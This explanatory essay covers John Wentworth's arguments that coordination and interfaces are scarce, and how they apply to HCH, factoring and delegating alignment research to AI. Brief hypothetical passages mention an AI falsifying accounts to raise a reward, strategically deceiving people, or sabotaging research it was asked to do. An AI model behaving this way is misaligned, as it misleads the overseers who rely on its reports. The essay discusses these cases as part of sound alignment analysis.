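# John Wentworth on Coordination and Interfaces as Scarce Resources

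## Coordination as a limit on what people can produce together

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In early 2020 he published two economics essays on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of that field's discussion. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* came out on 25 January 2020, and *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* was out by mid-March. In the first, Wentworth argues that modern economies lose a great deal because people who could produce something together do not find, inform or understand one another. In the second, he argues that translating between specialists, or between a person and a complicated system, is hard and expensive work that the world has too little of.

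In August 2022 Wentworth cited both essays in an argument against plans to solve hard problems by factoring them, which means splitting them into parts that people or AI systems can work on separately and then combine. Some proposals for safe AI depend on factoring, including HCH, in which a person answers a question with help from many copies of themselves. If people lose much of their joint output because they coordinate poorly, splitting a problem into a thousand parts creates many more places for such losses. The case against factoring therefore depends on an economic claim that needs to be tested separately.

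### Taut constraints

A constraint is a limit on how much someone can produce. Wentworth calls a constraint taut if loosening it slightly would raise output a lot. One of his examples is a small company that makes doilies, which are ornamental mats. Plenty of the some 300 million Americans would surely buy them, but the owner cannot tell which ones, has trouble reaching them, and may never learn that they would have preferred a slightly different pattern.

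Suppose the workshop can make 100 doilies a week at a profit of $5 each, and can reach only 60 buyers, who take one each. Then

weekly profit = $5 × (the smaller of capacity and buyers) = $5 × 60 = $300.

A 61st buyer would raise profit by $5, to $305, so the limit on buyers is taut. The limit on capacity is slack because 40 units are already idle, and capacity for a 101st doily would add nothing. Economists call the $5 a shadow price, the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit.

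The shadow price describes only the next unit. Capacity still matters to this workshop, because profit would drop to $250 if capacity fell to 50 doilies. Once the owner reaches 110 buyers, capacity becomes the limit, so one more doily of capacity adds $5 and one more buyer adds nothing.

This is why Wentworth looks at prices. The owner in the example would pay a marketer up to $5 a week for each regular buyer, but nothing for a faster machine. If people across the economy pay unusually well to relax one kind of constraint, he reasons, that constraint is probably taut.

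### The argument from pay

Wentworth begins by showing that coordination failures are ordinary. His first example is a car dealership where the sales staff did not know which cars the marketing staff had advertised. *Coordination Economy* (2017), a blog post with an early version of the same argument, identifies the dealership as Carlypso, an online dealer where marketing posted its advertisements each afternoon for the next day. When customers called about, say, the 2012 Explorer for $20,000, the sales staff had about a hundred Explorers available and did not know which one they meant. The developers planned an automated advertising system and a search tool for the sales team, but a month later they had started neither. Then the project manager, Joe, asked the man who posted the ads to copy his spreadsheet into a shared document. This took five minutes and no code, and by the post's estimate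 it fixed 80% of the problem.

Wentworth also gives an example from science. Biologists with very large datasets struggle with statistical problems that probably have close analogues in econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods. He thinks both sides would be happy to work together, but they hardly ever talk, and they use different words for the same things.

Nobody in these stories is hiding anything, which separates Wentworth's subject from much of what game theorists study under the same name. In a standard example of theirs, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other. Under a related post, *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, one reader doubted that the distinction is so neat, arguing that missing information nearly always comes mixed with conflicting goals and distrust, which may be why nobody passed the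 information on. The reply was that information problems should be expected to grow over time, though the trust problems have the same root. The dealership is a good example of Wentworth's view, and a government agency guarding its files from a rival is an example of the reader's.

Wentworth's two government examples also need some correction. He writes that during the US invasion of Grenada in 1983, the marines held one side of the island and the army held the other, their radios were incompatible, and an officer who wanted to reach his counterpart had to find a pay phone and go through Fort Bragg, an army base in North Carolina. Official military histories describe the radio trouble, but the phone call is less certain. In the usual version, one soldier called Fort Bragg to get air support, which doesn't show that the services routinely reached each other this way. On the attacks of 11 September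 2001, Wentworth writes that US agencies had all the information needed to stop them and that a crucial fax went unchecked. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report documents serious failures to share information, including the CIA's failure to tell the FBI promptly about two of the future hijackers. But its list of missed opportunities includes no such fax, and the commissioners wrote that they could not know whether any single step would have defeated the plot. Both cases are still coordination failures, but neither supports the idea that delivering one message would have solved the problem.

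Wentworth then turns to the people who fix these failures. Entrepreneurs bring together engineers, investors, suppliers and customers; investment bankers connect companies with investors; real estate developers deal with landowners, builders, regulators and renters. These jobs pay well, as does management, and Wentworth adds that within each, people who handle more complicated coordination tend to earn more. He finds the same pattern among technology companies. Google matches websites to people who may want them, Amazon and eBay match buyers to sellers, and Uber matches drivers to riders. He concludes from these examples that coordination is a very taut constraint in today's economy.

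Wentworth also thinks the coordination constraint is getting tighter. Over about fifty years, travel became ordinary and communication became cheap, so a doily maker can now sell to the whole country or beyond. But human brains have stayed the same, and nobody can keep track of thousands of people, let alone billions. The constraint could tighten without anybody getting worse at coordinating. If a doily workshop can make only 50 doilies and reach 60 buyers, its capacity limits its sales. If it gets better machines, the same 60 buyers become the limit. The argument has a gap, though, because cheap communication also loosens the constraint, as with the search engines and online marketplaces that Wentworth himself lists. Whether the constraint has tightened on balance depends on which effect was larger, and he doesn't measure either.

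Wentworth's model implies that a freelancer who wants more money should probably work on finding clients before improving their craft. A new business should worry about how to find interested buyers and make them aware of the product, since this should matter more for profit than quality does. A reply under the post, apparently by Wentworth, explains that the product has to be good enough, but past that point extra effort on quality stops being worthwhile much sooner than extra effort on reaching people. Wentworth also expects large organizations to push people into standard roles. A colleague who cannot get to know John or Allan can still know roughly what a lawyer or a developer does. People lose some individuality in standard roles, but they accept this because otherwise they could not work together at all.

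Wentworth illustrates the coordination load with a mortgage startup where he once worked, which had eight internal departments and regular dealings with at least a dozen outside companies. Readers gave similar counts, including a startup of about 50 employees with more than 60 suppliers. These counts don't establish whether coordination limited those companies more than money or a mediocre product did.

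### Objections to the step from pay to scarcity

The list of occupations is the weakest part of the argument, because Wentworth picked jobs that came to mind. Surgeons are among the highest-paid workers in the US, but they are paid mainly for their skill at surgery. Dispatchers and receptionists coordinate people all day for modest wages. His comparison within occupations is better because it holds the type of work roughly fixed, but it could also be explained by the amount of money involved. A banker on a deal with more parties usually handles more money, and a small improvement in judgment is worth more when the sums are larger.

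Coordinators can also collect what economists call rent, which is income from controlling something others need. One commenter on the post argued that they are in the best position to do so. Network effects make a marketplace hard to leave, so its owner can charge for access and decide which dealings to allow. In the doily example, if a single website is the only route to buyers, it can take $4 of the $5 profit on each sale even if serving the sale costs it ten cents. The fee shows that access to buyers is valuable to the workshop, but not that connecting people is inherently difficult. If the site forbids sellers to contact customers directly, it causes part of the scarcity it is paid to relieve.

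High pay can also understate the coordination problem. Another commenter pointed out that much of the value of better coordination goes to people who never pay for it, as with conferences, meetups, or GiveWell, which publishes research on charities for donors to use. On this view, society underinvests in solving the problem. Somebody answered that in many areas, including most marketplaces, the coordinator takes all the profit. The reply was that businesses rarely capture anywhere near the whole gain they create. Both sides can be right about different cases, so a salary can overstate or understate how taut the constraint is.

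Wentworth had encountered the rent objection in a discussion before he wrote the post. He accepted that network effects matter for Google and Facebook, but gave examples where he saw no monopoly: academics who carry methods from one field to another, employees who work across departments, and the reform of the US military after Grenada. He said the gain in these cases comes from breaking down language barriers and closed groups. He also conceded that he might be conflating removing barriers between existing groups with building new markets.

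That concession weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. The very high incomes on his list belong mostly to people who built firms or markets, but the clearest gains in output come from removing barriers, which often earns unremarkable pay. Joe's five minutes at Carlypso may have been, as the 2017 blog post puts it, the most valuable minutes he ever worked there, yet nothing in the story suggests that anyone paid him extra for them. The best evidence that coordination was a taut constraint at Carlypso is that the sales team knew the next day which cars customers were asking about.

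A review attached to *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* lists reasons why coordinators might be scarce, which helps clarify what they are paid for. The work may be unpleasant and risky, schools may neglect to teach it, and it may require other scarce things, such as trust, credentials, money or legal privileges. If schools are the problem, better training would help. But if a developer earns a fortune because few people have the capital and permits, then part of what looks like a wage for coordinating is a return on capital and permits, and adding a thousand graduates with excellent people skills would change little.

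High pay is therefore reasonable evidence that customers and employers value being connected, and the pattern's appearance in varied industries supports Wentworth's view. But high pay cannot establish that coordination is the main limit on the economy, let alone identify what is holding back a particular team. Finding that out requires loosening the suspected limit and seeing whether output rises.

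### Research teams

Research is harder to coordinate than car sales, because the person who needs a piece of information may not know that it exists. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible one-to-one conversations, a formula that the software engineer Fred Brooks used in the 1970s to explain why large programming teams make slow progress. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times the pairs. If every pair needed half an hour a week, each person would spend four and a half hours a week in conversation on the small team and 49.5 hours on the large one, which would leave no time for research.

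A sensible organization would instead split the hundred people into ten groups of ten, let everyone talk within a group, and have only the ten group leaders talk to each other. That leaves 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 among the leaders, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number. This helps only if the work divides along the same lines, so that most of what a person needs is known inside the group and the leaders can recognize and pass on the rest. Messages also degrade as they are passed along. *Coordination Economy* compares a manager who writes exact specifications for developers to the children's game of telephone, and recommends passing on the goal and the reasoning so that recipients can correct what got garbled.

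Shared concepts also reduce the need for direct contact between people. A reader of Wentworth's post observed that someone with a map of a city does not need to find a person who knows the city. Similarly, a chemist can use a measurement from a stranger's laboratory because both chemists mean the same thing by a mole. This works once a field has settled its terms and found them useful, but not while researchers still disagree about what the problem is.

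Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization in California, thought his own field was in that condition. In February 2023 he argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". By stacking he meant roughly that a team of highly skilled researchers four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each new person capable of leading research set off in a new direction. He had tried several ways of getting such people to lead in the same direction to shorten the work, and had failed.

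One commenter objected to judging coordination by whether a project speeds up in proportion to its staff, because almost no complex project does. If a thousand people can build a nuclear power plant, nobody expects a million to build it a thousand times faster. The commenter added that good researchers are not usually good managers, so a few failed attempts at organizing them prove little. The commenter proposed having a very large number of small teams work on independent ideas, and merging teams only where someone can name the steps by which merging would save time.

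This accepts Soares's observation but disputes what follows from it. Independent teams can raise the chance of success without coordinating. If each of 100 teams had a 1% chance of a breakthrough, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But teams that read the same papers are unlikely to be fully independent, and someone still has to recognize the breakthrough. Adding teams also doesn't shorten any single line of work. If the solution needs ten insights, each building on the last, a hundred teams all starting at the beginning do not help much. Soares was worried about this kind of serial time.

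Wentworth's later writing treats the difficulty as something people can invest in reducing. In September 2021 he published *Coordination Schemes Are Capital Investments* and, seventeen days later, *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*. A capital investment, such as a machine, takes effort at the start and saves effort over many uses. Counting pairs shows when a shared vocabulary would be worth learning. Suppose each person needs ten hours to learn it, and each pair then saves an hour of explaining themselves to each other, which is two hours of working time. A team of ten would spend 100 hours to save 90, while a team of a hundred would spend 1,000 to save 9,900. This calculation leaves out the work of devising the vocabulary, which in a young field may be most of the research.

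By then Wentworth was already applying the 2020 essays to how people split up problems. On 13 November 2021, he commented on a published discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and several anonymous participants. He linked to the essays as the general reasoning behind a prediction he had made about experiments at Ought, an organization that studied how people can divide up difficult thinking. He had expected the people in the experiments to mostly fail to coordinate on any problem that didn't already have an obvious way to split it.

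## Interfaces between specialists, and between experts and clients

People who have found each other and want the same thing can still fail to work together because they describe the work in different terms. Wentworth's second economics essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, is about the difficulty of translating between these descriptions. Its first example involves one person and a machine.

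Don Norman, who writes about the design of everyday objects, once owned a refrigerator with two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for the fresh food. He found that he couldn't set the two temperatures independently. The refrigerator had one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either changed both temperatures.

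Suppose, to simplify, that the first control sets total cooling at 100 units and the second sends 70% of it to the freezer. The freezer gets 70 units and the fresh food gets 30. Norman wants 40 for the fresh food and no change in the freezer. If he lowers the freezer's share to 60%, the fresh food gets its 40 but the freezer drops to 60. If he raises the total to about 133 instead, the fresh food again gets 40, but the freezer climbs to 93. He has to change both controls at once, using

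total cooling = freezer + fresh food = 70 + 40 = 110

freezer's share = freezer ÷ total cooling = 70 ÷ 110 ≈ 64%.

A pair of dials that accepted the two amounts and did this arithmetic would be a good interface, which is Wentworth's word for any tool, method or person that translates between two differently structured systems or points of view. The manufacturer saved the cost of a second cooling unit and left the translation to the customer.

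Accurate labels, such as "total cold" and "share to freezer", would have solved most of Norman's problem. Designers know many such tricks, like putting a handle on a door that people should pull and a flat plate on one they should push. These work because doors and refrigerators are simple. An accurate summary of contract law would fill a book, and a shop owner who had read it would still need practice to draft a lease. So the owner pays a lawyer, who finds out what the owner wants and puts it into terms that a court will enforce. Programmers similarly translate between customers and computers, and some small software companies make a living by putting a usable front end on a government system for visas or patents. Wentworth takes the money spent on such services as a sign that interfaces to complex systems are scarce. This inference has the same weaknesses as his argument from coordinators'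 pay.

One reviewer of the essay asked what is not an interface. Wentworth's definition makes a janitor an interface to brooms and buckets, and a fruit an interface between a plant's chemistry and what animals can eat. Another reader noted that if Amazon is an interface between factories and shoppers, then a mining company is one between the Earth and the factories. If all useful work is interface design, then the claim that interfaces are scarce means little more than that useful things cost money.

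Wentworth also makes a narrower claim, which survives this, that translation makes up a large part of the cost where a system is complicated and its structure is very different from the structure of what people want. To estimate that part for any job, one can ask how much cheaper the job would be if the customer already thought in the system's terms. Mining would be hardly any cheaper, because somebody still has to dig up the ore, but a shop owner who knew contract law could draft a routine lease in an evening. Unlike the broad version, the narrower claim could turn out to be wrong. In 2020 Wentworth used it to predict that augmented reality, which overlays computer images on real surroundings, would lag far behind virtual reality, because a programmer can decide what objects exist in a virtual room but not in somebody's kitchen.

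### Specialists who share a goal

Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to keep a web page as it was but "put this part at the top". The engineer did so, and everything else moved down. The designer objected that nothing else should move. The engineer answered that putting something at the top pushes the rest down. They argued for about 30 minutes, until it turned out that the designer's tools built a page from the bottom up and the engineer's built it from the top down.

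If a page has three equal blocks, their positions measured from the bottom are 0, 1 and 2. A new block on top takes position 3, and the others keep their numbers. Measured from the top, the new block takes position 0, and the others' numbers each go up by one. Both descriptions can be true of the same finished page.

The designer and engineer had no trouble finding each other and nothing to gain from a misunderstanding. An introduction could help the doily maker who cannot find buyers, and the car dealership's sales staff understood the advertising spreadsheet as soon as someone shared it, but neither remedy would have helped with the web page. Coordination and interface problems overlap, since people who misunderstand each other are also coordinating badly, but here somebody has to learn both ways of describing the page. Wentworth thinks this can justify having a project manager sit in on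 conversations that look too small to need one. The designer and engineer knew they were failing to understand each other, but when both sides wrongly believe they have succeeded, they may find out only after the work is done.

Wentworth's largest example of creating human interfaces is the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, in which Congress tried to make the branches of the US military work together. He writes that nobody could become a lieutenant or higher without first completing a "joint mission" with other branches. That cannot be right, because second lieutenant is the lowest commissioned rank in the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Act required a joint duty assignment, a posting that usually lasts years, for promotion to brigadier general or, in the Navy, to the lowest grade of rear admiral. It allowed waivers, for instance for medical officers and chaplains. Wentworth also writes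 that the top commanders all opposed the bill and that every one of them praised it to Congress after the first Iraq war. The service chiefs did fight it, but those in office in 1985 and 1986 had all retired before that war, so such a complete reversal is doubtful.

With the rank corrected, the Act is still an example of Wentworth's point, though a smaller one. Congress made ambitious colonels and Navy captains spend time among the other services so that future generals and admirals would know how those services worked. It also made joint postings, which many officers had avoided, good for their careers. Any improvement could have come from better understanding or from weaker rivalry between the services, and we can't separate the two using this example.

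### How much knowledge a team has to share

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI alignment, doubts that a large project could succeed just by putting a translator between each pair of specialists. Commenting on Wentworth's 2022 post against factoring, he granted that ten people can design a better, more complex device than any one of them could alone. But in his years in engineering, he found that they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge of the task overlaps heavily. He blamed leaky abstractions. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people ignore details, and it leaks when one of those details turns out to matter.

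In his last engineering job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the end users needed. He wasn't the best person on the team at any of these, but he did them all because a problem in one area sometimes has its best fix in another. The best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, but an engineer given only the laser problem would have looked for a better laser. The best fix for a chip problem is sometimes to discover that users need something slightly different.

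Byrnes added that nobody could replace the ten people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time. Arithmetic supports him. If *N* people share *T* hours of work equally and each needs *c* hours to learn the background, *T* − *Nc* hours are left for new work. On a 1,000-hour project with eight hours of background per person, ten people have 920 hours left for new work, and a hundred people have 200. If the background takes ten hours, the hundred people have no time left for new work.

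Writing a better summary for each newcomer would reduce *c*, but whoever writes a summary has to know in advance what will matter. In another discussion, Byrnes described someone who sits quietly through a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea they tried last week without success, and then speaks up at once. If they had handed in a report and left, they probably wouldn't have mentioned the failed attempt, because they had no reason to include it.

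Research on software teams offers some support for letting details cross boundaries. Stanford HAI's *Human Centered AI Boundaries Between UX and Software Roles Are Evolving* describes research by Subramonyam and colleagues on designers and engineers. They recommend that the two sides delay finalizing their specifications for as long as possible. Each side makes a rough version of its part, and they adjust the parts to fit each other over several rounds. In this account, leaky abstractions are useful because they carry information across a boundary that would otherwise block it. This is compatible with Byrnes's complaint, because leaks do the most damage when the people on either side of the boundary have stopped talking to each other.

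In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth says he thinks complicated problems do have clean divisions, but that the problem determines where they lie, and a manager who picks them in advance will usually pick badly. He retells a colleague's story about an office where one team has to make a big pile of rocks and another tests widgets. Management has decided that the teams need to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester proposes to clear the ground by having all the company's rocks hauled away. The manager sees no effect on office space and approves.

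His example of a good division comes from physics. In a container of gas, a tiny uncertainty about the molecules' positions soon makes the individual molecules almost entirely unpredictable, and only the total energy still matters much later. Someone working with the gas can therefore use that number and ignore the rest. But physicists had to discover this by studying gases, and a young research field may not yet know which of its own quantities can be used this way.

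### Buying work that the buyer cannot judge

Some purchases need almost no translation between buyer and seller. A driver buying gasoline only has to specify the grade, amount, time and place, because existing standards settle everything else. Many sellers can compete on price because every buyer means the same thing by the order. Wentworth contrasts this with hiring someone for intellectual work, where the buyer often cannot specify what they want or tell a good job from a sloppy one afterwards.

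In the worst case there is no deal, as in the lemon problem. Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one $4,000, half the cars on offer are good, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,000, so owners who want $8,000 for a good car keep it, and only the bad cars are left for sale. A cheap and trustworthy inspection would bring the good cars back to the market.

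Anyone who delegates part of a research problem can end up in the car buyer's position. Say a biologist asks a statistician whether any genes are more active in patients than in healthy volunteers. The statistician compares 20,000 genes and returns those for which a difference at least as large would turn up by chance less than 0.3% of the time. Even if no gene really differed, about 60 would make the list (20,000 × 0.003), and a biologist who doesn't know this can't use the result properly. Rerunning the calculation also wouldn't reveal that the differences came from the laboratory processing all the patients' samples on Monday and all the volunteers' on Tuesday. Both people could miss this, because the statistician never saw the schedule and the biologist didn't know it mattered.

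A research subtask therefore needs a request that the solver will interpret as intended, a result that the requester can use, and a way to check that result against the purpose of the larger project. If any of these requires knowing the whole project, the subtask isn't self-contained, even if its description is short.

### The ignorant client

In March 2023 Wentworth applied this reasoning to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other. The expert explains that the job is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource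 thinking they could not do themselves. If people hand alignment research to an AI, they will be the client.

In his example of a failure, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though the answer doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Wentworth had in mind GPT-3, a 2020 model that continued whatever text it received. Developers have since trained chatbots to answer questions, so this exact mistake is less likely now, but Wentworth expected real failures to be subtler than his example.

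Wentworth thinks better experts would not help such a client, because it takes some expertise to recognize an expert. Someone who trains an AI by rewarding good alignment research has to know which research is good. Trial and error doesn't help either if nobody notices the errors. He sees some value in better user interfaces and cites a bomber with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear. Pilots retracted the wheels by mistake until someone fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever. (He guesses that it was a B-52; the story is usually about the B-17 of the Second World War.) But whoever adds the rubber wheel must already know which mistake to prevent. So he mainly advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge would help.

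Critics replied that this proves too much, since companies build iPhones and airliners, which no single person could design, by having people rely on work they could not have done themselves. Wentworth answered that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the boss could have done the task, the product is fairly standard, or other experts catch the worst errors, as doctors do for patients who cannot judge a treatment. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a custom app to track customers. The app is a mess. A commenter objected that nobody needs to write code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed, but said his uncle still couldn't pick out a competent developer and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one.

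Another commenter suggested paying for results instead of effort. President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organization that landed astronauts on the Moon and brought them home. He wouldn't have needed to understand rockets, because anyone could have seen whether the astronauts had returned. Wentworth accepted most of this. But when a client pays for results, the difficulty lies in testing for success, and nobody has an equally plain test for whether an AI much more capable than people will do what people intend.

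### Checking and producing

A review attached to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* faults Wentworth for neglecting his opponents' main source of hope, that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no better able to convince others than someone with a wrong answer. The reviewer still sees a danger that a reckless laboratory will consult its own AI and proceed with a bad plan.

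Wentworth returned to the question in June 2024, when he tried to explain his disagreement with Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who devised HCH. He thinks people take the rule about checking from computer science, where it holds for a class of problems called NP, roughly those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it offers no evidence about other problems. Choosing the best refrigerator for one's own long-term values is not in NP, because nobody can write down the test. He suspects that most things in his house are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a desk and screen can seem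 fine but leave him with a sore neck hours later.

Several readers objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*, when their claim was that checking is *easier* than producing. A shopper who misses a flaw in a refrigerator is still far better off than one who tries to build a refrigerator. One reader also denied that Christiano thinks delegation is generally easy, and said that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is good. Wentworth replied that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot check it. He suggested that such properties might include whether an AI is strategically deceiving people and whether its idea of "human" will match ours in new situations. He still thought delegating most alignment work had a significant chance of success, but didn't expect it to usually work.

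The readers are right about refrigerators, and Wentworth is right that a hidden flaw in a powerful AI could do far more harm than a sore neck. The case for delegating research to an AI depends on how many bad proposals pass review. Suppose 10% of an AI's research proposals are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts 90 sound and 180 flawed, so a third of the accepted proposals are sound. Having a second reviewer with the same error rates check the accepted proposals would raise that share to about 69% if the two judged independently, but would leave it at a third if they had the same blind spots. A third is much better than 10%, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an AI with anything irreversible.

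In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which kinds of alignment research people can check well enough to automate. He is most hopeful about research people can test with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks much alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging, though it is harder to judge than a task with a single score to raise. He worries more about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Alignment researchers, he notes, already disagree about which existing conceptual work is good.

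A computer can confirm that the conclusion of a formal proof follows from its premises, but someone still has to decide whether the premises describe what people want. A reader of the interfaces essay made this point about software, saying that a program proved correct is only as good as the specification used in the proof. In 2024, Wentworth made the same point about shopping. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he couldn't tell whether the AI had made the right assumptions about his values.

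Carlsmith also considers the argument that people must be able to recognize good alignment research, since otherwise they could not solve the problem without AI either. He thinks the argument has some force, but notes that researchers judge their colleagues partly by how those colleagues work. They often have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying, but may not have it with an AI. If the AI might be sabotaging its research, the checks have to be even stronger.

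He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for judging everything else, including methods for detecting sabotage. This is more promising than asking an AI for a finished solution, because people can catch many errors in the early stages. But researchers can measure how well a method of judging works only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, and those tests cannot fully show that it will work on conceptual questions, where they would have to trust it and may never learn the answer.

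## Wentworth's case against HCH, a tree of delegated questions

Paul Christiano designed HCH around an AI that imitates someone people already trust. In January 2016 he asked readers to imagine a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

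In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Ben Pace connects the idea to iterated amplification, a proposed solution to the alignment problem. Developers start by training a model to imitate how Hugh answers questions in, say, 15 minutes. Then they let Hugh pass parts of harder questions to the model and train a new model to imitate Hugh with this help. Each repetition adds roughly one level of copies below Hugh.

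Training an AI to imitate a person for 15 minutes seemed safer than training it to get results. If developers reward an AI whenever a company's reported profits rise, it may learn to falsify the accounts. An AI trained to write what an honest accountant would write in the next 15 minutes isn't rewarded for raising reported profits. But it also can't do anything the accountant couldn't do in 15 minutes. Christiano hoped that delegation would overcome this limit.

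Christiano called HCH the best way he knew, for the time being, to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems. For example, a Hugh who is wary of the answers he receives makes the system safer but less capable, and Christiano didn't know whether a prudent person could make it both safe and capable.

Suppose each person asks two subquestions and the tree stops ten levels below the top. The number of people is

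1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047.

At 15 minutes each, they work for about 512 hours in total. One person would need almost 13 forty-hour weeks to do as much, but could use what they learned in the first week during the last. Nobody in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes. If everyone needs five minutes to understand their question, and everyone above the bottom level needs another five to write subquestions and combine the answers, only about 256 hours are left for solving problems.

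### The comparison with bureaucracy

Wentworth heard about HCH from Christiano in the summer of 2019 and thought it was hopeless. He didn't mention it in his two 2020 economics essays, although *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* has a section on AI alignment as a problem of interface design. In *The Plan* (2021), an overview of his research priorities, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would fail for the same reasons real bureaucracies do. In the comments, he gave the scarcity of interfaces as his main explanation. He made the full argument in his August 2022 post against factoring.

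He labelled the 2022 post a rant and warned that it gave his intuitions, not his considered opinions, which he said were usually kinder. One reader complained that a deliberately one-sided post leaves other people to correct its mistakes. Wentworth accepted the criticism but said that he might never have got around to writing a balanced version. The argument has four steps:

1. HCH is a bureaucracy, because people in it pass work down a hierarchy and pass answers back up.
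2. Bureaucracies fail largely because coordination and good interfaces are scarce, even when the staff mean well.
3. The copies in HCH imitate humans, so they would fail in the same ways.
4. Aligning an AI involves many subproblems, and a single one that people cannot factor may block the whole plan.

A reader of *The Plan* questioned the comparison between HCH and bureaucracy. The reader thought that bosses in a bureaucracy give orders and subordinates obey, whereas Hugh considers what his copies report and makes up his own mind. Wentworth answered that junior staff in every bureaucracy he had worked in or around made many decisions themselves, because no boss can write instructions for every case. He added that much information also travels upward. Government intelligence services exist largely to help the person at the top decide, as HCH would, and he had seen no sign that they work better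 than other bureaucracies. This answers the reader's objection, though it rests on his impression rather than measurements.

People have found some good ways to factor problems, such as assembly lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. Wentworth argues that new ones are hard to find, and that a plan for alignment needs many of them. If a plan has 200 subproblems, and people have an independent 99% chance of factoring each one, the chance that they can factor them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This calculation assumes that every subproblem is essential. Researchers who get stuck can often find another approach, so a single failure would not always make the plan fail.

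A commenter thought that companies refute the argument, since groups do things that individuals cannot, and nearly every startup that sells for over $100 million has more than 100 employees. Wentworth replied that becoming valuable leads companies to hire people, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He accepted that 100 people get more done in a month than one person, but he doubts that this holds when each person does only a small, simple piece. Another commenter guessed from his own programming projects that output grows with the square root of a team's size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. That would be an excellent return if the extra 99 people were nearly free. But programmers usually stay on a project for weeks or months, so their success is weak evidence of what people with 15 minutes each can do.

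### Copies who want the same thing

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, thought Wentworth had applied his intuitions about human institutions to HCH without justification. Copies of Hugh share the same interests, unlike real employees. Real employees are also expensive, and Dai asked whether coordination is still scarce when an organization can cheaply add more coordinators. In the economic theories he had studied, conflicting interests explain nearly all the costs of doing business with other people. Without such conflicts, he argued, it would be hard to explain why large firms exist.

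On the cost of labor, Wentworth replied that if adding coordinators kept helping, he would expect most institutions to spend the largest share of their budgets on them, but they do not. He added that this inference could be wrong, because managers do the hiring and may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence. He also gave Dai's point some weight because very good coordinators are extremely expensive.

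On shared interests, Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same economics. He concluded that a major limit on what groups can do is credit assignment, which means working out which contributions caused a joint success or failure. Suppose the top answer in the tree of 2,047 people turns out to be wrong, even though nobody was selfish. If everyone can tell which of their two subanswers is faulty, they can trace the mistake to the bottom in ten steps. If they can't, they may have to check all 2,046 answers below the top. Even then they may not find a faulty one, because one copy may have assumed that costs include tax and another that they don't, and each may have answered correctly on that assumption.

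Wentworth thinks the information carried by credit and prices matters at least as much as the incentives they create, which economists usually emphasize. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, supported him with a story about a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours every week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends, so they replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Such a price could arise if, for example, five housemates each counted an infection as a $200,000 loss and one infection would spread to all of them. A one-in-a-million chance would then cost each of them 20 cents, or $1 in total. Someone who wanted to take a risk of 30 microcovids could pay $30 and go, without a meeting. The housemates already trusted one another to report their risks honestly.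 The charge helped because it let each person see what their plans would cost the others.

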